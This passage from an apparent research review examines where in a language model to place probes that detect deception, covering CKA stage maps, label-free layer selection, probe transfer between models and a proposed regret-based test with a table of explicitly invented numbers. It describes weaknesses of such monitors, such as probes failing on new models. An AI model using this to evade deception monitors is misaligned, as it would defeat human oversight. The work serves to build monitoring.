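Henry explains that the 94.5% came from an unfair comparison, because the experiment removed the direction at every handoff layer, an average of 2.57 per concept, but at only one layer in the control. When the number of layers and their depth were matched, the handoff layers did no better than chance (p = 0.456). Their advantage over the peaks therefore seems to come mostly from being deeper, which leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. Henry didn't match the random layers for depth, so the same explanation may apply to them.

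Removing a direction is also a different task from detecting one. In six models, Henry found that moving a difference-in-means probe between the peak and the handoff layer changed AUROC on held-out texts by 0.0055 on average, with a confidence interval that included zero. The kind of probe mattered more, with logistic regression averaging 0.998 and difference in means 0.965. Most of the gap came from deception, threat severity, causation and authorization.

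In the blog post *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, Henry presents the work as a basis for security monitoring and warns that a probe at the wrong layer picks up noise instead of the signal. The AUROC results for the two layers compared don't show this. The direction turns between layers, which matters if a developer trains a probe at one layer and uses it at another, but a monitor normally reads the layer it was trained on. The post also reports that handoff layers helped more with one attention design than another, a difference that disappeared when Henry added more models.

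The method needs too many labels to solve the shortage of deception examples. In Gemma-2-2B, 250 pairs were too few to estimate directions reliably. When Henry split the pairs in half, the two halves gave the same handoff layer for only 3 of 16 concepts in that model, and for 6 to 14 of 17 in seven others. Henry estimates that the slowest concepts, including deception, would need roughly 1,300 to 1,500 pairs, and a developer with that many good pairs could run a layer sweep instead. Human raters also judged only about 63% of the deception pairs valid, because the contrasting text often expressed the opposite of deception instead of merely lacking it.

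### Choosing a layer without labels

The published method most similar to placement by CKA is one for detecting hallucinations. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on each layer's activations. The best layer was always an intermediate one, but which one varied considerably between datasets and models. They tried several existing criteria for predicting it, including how many directions the activations spread over and how sharply they turn from one token to the next, but none worked reliably.

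They then developed a rule based on intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many numbers are needed to describe where an input lies among its neighbours. If $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ are the distances from input $i$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, one simple estimate from $n$ inputs is

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\left(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}\right)}$$

This dimension tends to peak in the middle of the model and often reaches a second, higher peak near the output. The rule is to choose the layer at the first peak, unless the dimension soon starts rising steadily above that peak. Wang and colleagues report that this consistently finds the best layer or one nearly as good. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects the wording of the output.

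This is the best evidence that the geometry of unlabelled activations can help place a detector. But the rule is based on a peak, not a boundary between stages, and a model can hallucinate without trying to mislead anyone. Wang and colleagues also designed the rule after the other criteria had failed, so it still needs testing on models and datasets that weren't used to design it.

*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal et al., 2026) tested a label-free score for choosing a layer on ordinary language tasks, mostly with small encoder models. The score combines three geometric properties with a mild preference for layers about 80% of the way through the model. Across 383 combinations of model, task and settings, the chosen layer scored 1.80 percentage points below the best one on average, compared with 3.00 for the last layer. Several simpler measures did worse than always using the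 last layer. Because the score favours layers near 80% depth, always using the layer at that depth would be a fairer baseline than the last one.

Batra and colleagues also found that the best layer depends on how the probe combines tokens. An early layer was best in 61.1% of runs when the probe averaged the tokens, and a late layer was best in 66.8% when it read a special summary token. This is another reason to build a map from the same tokens the monitor will read.

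*MM++* (2026) comes closer to using boundaries. To detect inputs unlike a model's training data, its method reads layers where entropy drops sharply from the previous layer. However, the method always adds the next-to-last layer, and it needs labels because it calculates entropy within known classes.

### Stages used for faster generation and for fine-tuning

Goel and colleagues used CKA boundaries to choose layers for speculative decoding, a way to speed up text generation. A small draft model predicts several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. The draft model predicts more accurately if it receives some of the large model's activations as input. By default, these come from three layers, one near the start, one in the middle and one near the end.

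Goel and colleagues tried two other ways of choosing three layers. The first searches for the set whose combined activations have the highest matrix entropy. The second limits each stage of the same search to layers just after a large change in the CKA matrix. The table shows how many tokens the large model accepted per pass, averaged over four settings.

| Layers the draft model reads | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
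|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 4.07 | 4.16 |
| Three default layers | 4.25 | 4.38 |
| Three layers chosen by entropy | 4.34 | 4.34 |
| Three layers chosen by entropy and CKA | 4.29 | 4.28 |

With three layers, adding the CKA step to entropy-based selection lowered the average in all eight combinations of model and setting. With two layers, it never raised the average. This evidence is limited because the settings changed only how the draft models generated text, so each language model provides effectively one comparison. The differences are also only about 1%. On Llama, the default layers beat both entropy alone and entropy with CKA. Goel and colleagues attribute this to Llama's layers being more interchangeable, which fits the large block in its CKA map.

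A probe layer chosen because it is just past a CKA boundary should have to outperform one chosen by a simple fixed rule. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from draft models, which use information about the next token rather than the information about deception or harm that a monitor needs.

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* uses stages to decide which layers to train. It compares activations for the same question in two languages and places the first boundary where their similarity, after rising quickly, begins to level off. For one dataset in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the similarity over the first four layers is 0.582, 0.640, 0.745 and 0.772. The boundary is at layer 2, counting from 0, because the increase per layer then drops from 0.105 to 0.027. The method also divides the middle stage into active layers and "idle" ones, where neighbouring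 layers have a cosine similarity above 0.94.

The boundaries alone don't determine which stage to train. To choose one, the researchers store one stage's weights at low precision and measure how much accuracy falls, then do the reverse, keeping only that stage at full precision. In Llama, the stage selected by this test was the active middle layers for three logic datasets but the first two layers for a set of maths problems. The stages differ greatly in length, so reducing precision in 18 layers may lower accuracy more than reducing it in two simply because more layers are affected.

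Training only the chosen stage beat training every layer in seven of eight comparisons, although several margins were smaller than the variation between runs. Every kind of fine-tuning lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy on the maths problems. The paper reports that other stages were worse choices. To show that the boundaries themselves matter, the chosen stage would also have to beat equally long blocks of consecutive layers that ignore the boundaries. Like these researchers, a monitor's developer would need labelled examples to choose among the stages.

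### Moving probes between models

A map of stages might also help a developer find the right layer when moving a probe to a new model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested the simpler approach of choosing the layer at the same relative depth. Because two models' activations aren't directly comparable, the method runs a shared set of "anchor" texts through both models and describes each new input by the angles between its activations and the anchors'. A probe trained on these angles in one model can then run on another without new labels.

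One version of Bakker and Louizos's probe reads a single layer, at the same relative depth in both models. The other joins the activations from every layer before measuring the angles, so it doesn't require matching layers between the models. The single-layer probes didn't consistently beat the all-layer ones across trivia, unsafe responses and maths, even though the researchers had used validation data to choose the depth.

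These are the all-layer probe's AUROCs for detecting unsafe responses:

| Where the probe runs | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| The model it was trained on | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Another of the original six models | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The BeaverTails results for the last three models are imprecise because those models gave few unsafe responses. The problem is clearer with a maths probe that predicts whether a solution will be correct. When transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, this probe scored 0.524, which is close to chance. A probe trained on that model's own activations scored about 0.785, so the activations did contain the information. The transferred probe read every layer, so a poor choice of layer can't explain its failure.

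Bakker and Louizos didn't try matching layers by stage. One way to do so would be to keep a probe at the same relative position within its stage. If a stage runs from layer $b$ to layer $b'$ in the old model and from $c$ to $c'$ in the new one, layer $\ell$ would become

$$\ell' = c + \frac{\ell-b}{b'-b}\,(c'-c)$$

A probe placed halfway through the second stage would stay halfway through that stage. Treating the whole model as one stage gives ordinary relative depth, so comparing the two methods would show whether the stage boundaries improve probe placement.

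### The case for and against CKA placement

The best argument for using CKA to place probes is that the choice of layer doesn't depend on the labelled examples, which may all be prompted lies. This can matter, since Moustafa and colleagues found that the better of two depths changed with the kind of lie. If a monitor reads several layers, a CKA map could also help a developer pick ones that represent text differently.

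However, CKA can stay high even where a deception signal disappears, as in the worked example, and many boundaries have bootstrap intervals too wide to identify a specific layer. Even a precise boundary doesn't determine whether the probe should go just before it, just after it or in the middle of a stage. A researcher who tried all three and reported the best would still be using the labels to choose the layer.

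The potential gain may also be small. Even a perfect map can only recover the performance lost by probing the default layer, and on familiar data performance often varies little between layers. A developer with enough labels can also avoid choosing a single layer by reading many. CKA placement could therefore help most on unfamiliar kinds of deception, where layers differ more and labels are scarce, but nobody seems to have tested it there.

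### A decisive test

In a fair test, researchers would fix the map of stages before anyone sees the labels. They would choose the texts, the tokens, the version of CKA, the changepoint method and a rule for choosing a single layer from the boundaries. They could develop that rule on some models and behaviours, as long as they published it before testing it on others.

They would then train the same kind of probe on one kind of deception, such as lies the model was told to tell, and compare the map's layer with four alternatives:

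- the middle layer
- a random layer from the same band, for example within four layers of the map's choice
- the layer picked by a sweep with a small number of labelled examples
- all layers together

The random layer is there because Henry's handoff layers lost their advantage once the control was at the same depth. The all-layer monitor can follow the simple design in *Telling FIBS*, which averages the scores of separate probes and drops any layer whose probe has a training loss of 0.6 or more, where constant guessing gives about 0.69. All six of its layers passed. The rule uses only training data, so it can't tune the monitor to the test data.

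The natural measure is regret, the gap between the best layer's held-out score and the chosen layer's:

$$R(\hat\ell) = \max_{\ell} M(\ell) - M(\hat\ell)$$

Batra and colleagues' figures of 1.80 and 3.00 points are regrets in this sense. $M$ could be AUROC, but the researchers should repeat the calculation with recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The all-layer monitor can have negative regret because it may outperform every single-layer monitor.

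Noise inflates regret. If 32 layers were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would look about 0.04 better than average. Choosing the best layer on half of the test examples and scoring it on the other half avoids this. Comparisons between methods aren't affected, because the best layer's score cancels out:

$$R(a) - R(b) = M(b) - M(a)$$

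The held-out tests should include models from new families and kinds of deception absent from training, especially lies that a model learned to tell. Here is how the results for one 32-layer model might look, using invented numbers.

| Method | Sandbagging | Insider trading | Secret learned in training | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0 |
| CKA map (layer 12) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.023 |
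| Random layer from 8–16 (average) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.023 |
| Middle layer (16) | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.030 |
| Sweep with 20 examples (layer 19) | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.047 |
| All layers together | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.003 |

The layer chosen with the map beats the middle layer and has half the regret of the small sweep, but a random layer nearby does just as well, so the map's exact boundaries contributed nothing. At most, the map indicated a better depth, and a fixed rule of "three-eighths of the way up" would have picked the same layer. The map would be worth having only if it also led to the right depth in other models where the fixed rule did not. Even then, a developer who could read all the layers would have no reason to use it.

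One model can't settle this, and neither can a handful. Suppose the difference in regret between the map and the middle layer averages 0.02 but varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.04. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

$$\left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.04}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 31$$

independent models, however many prompts they ran on each.
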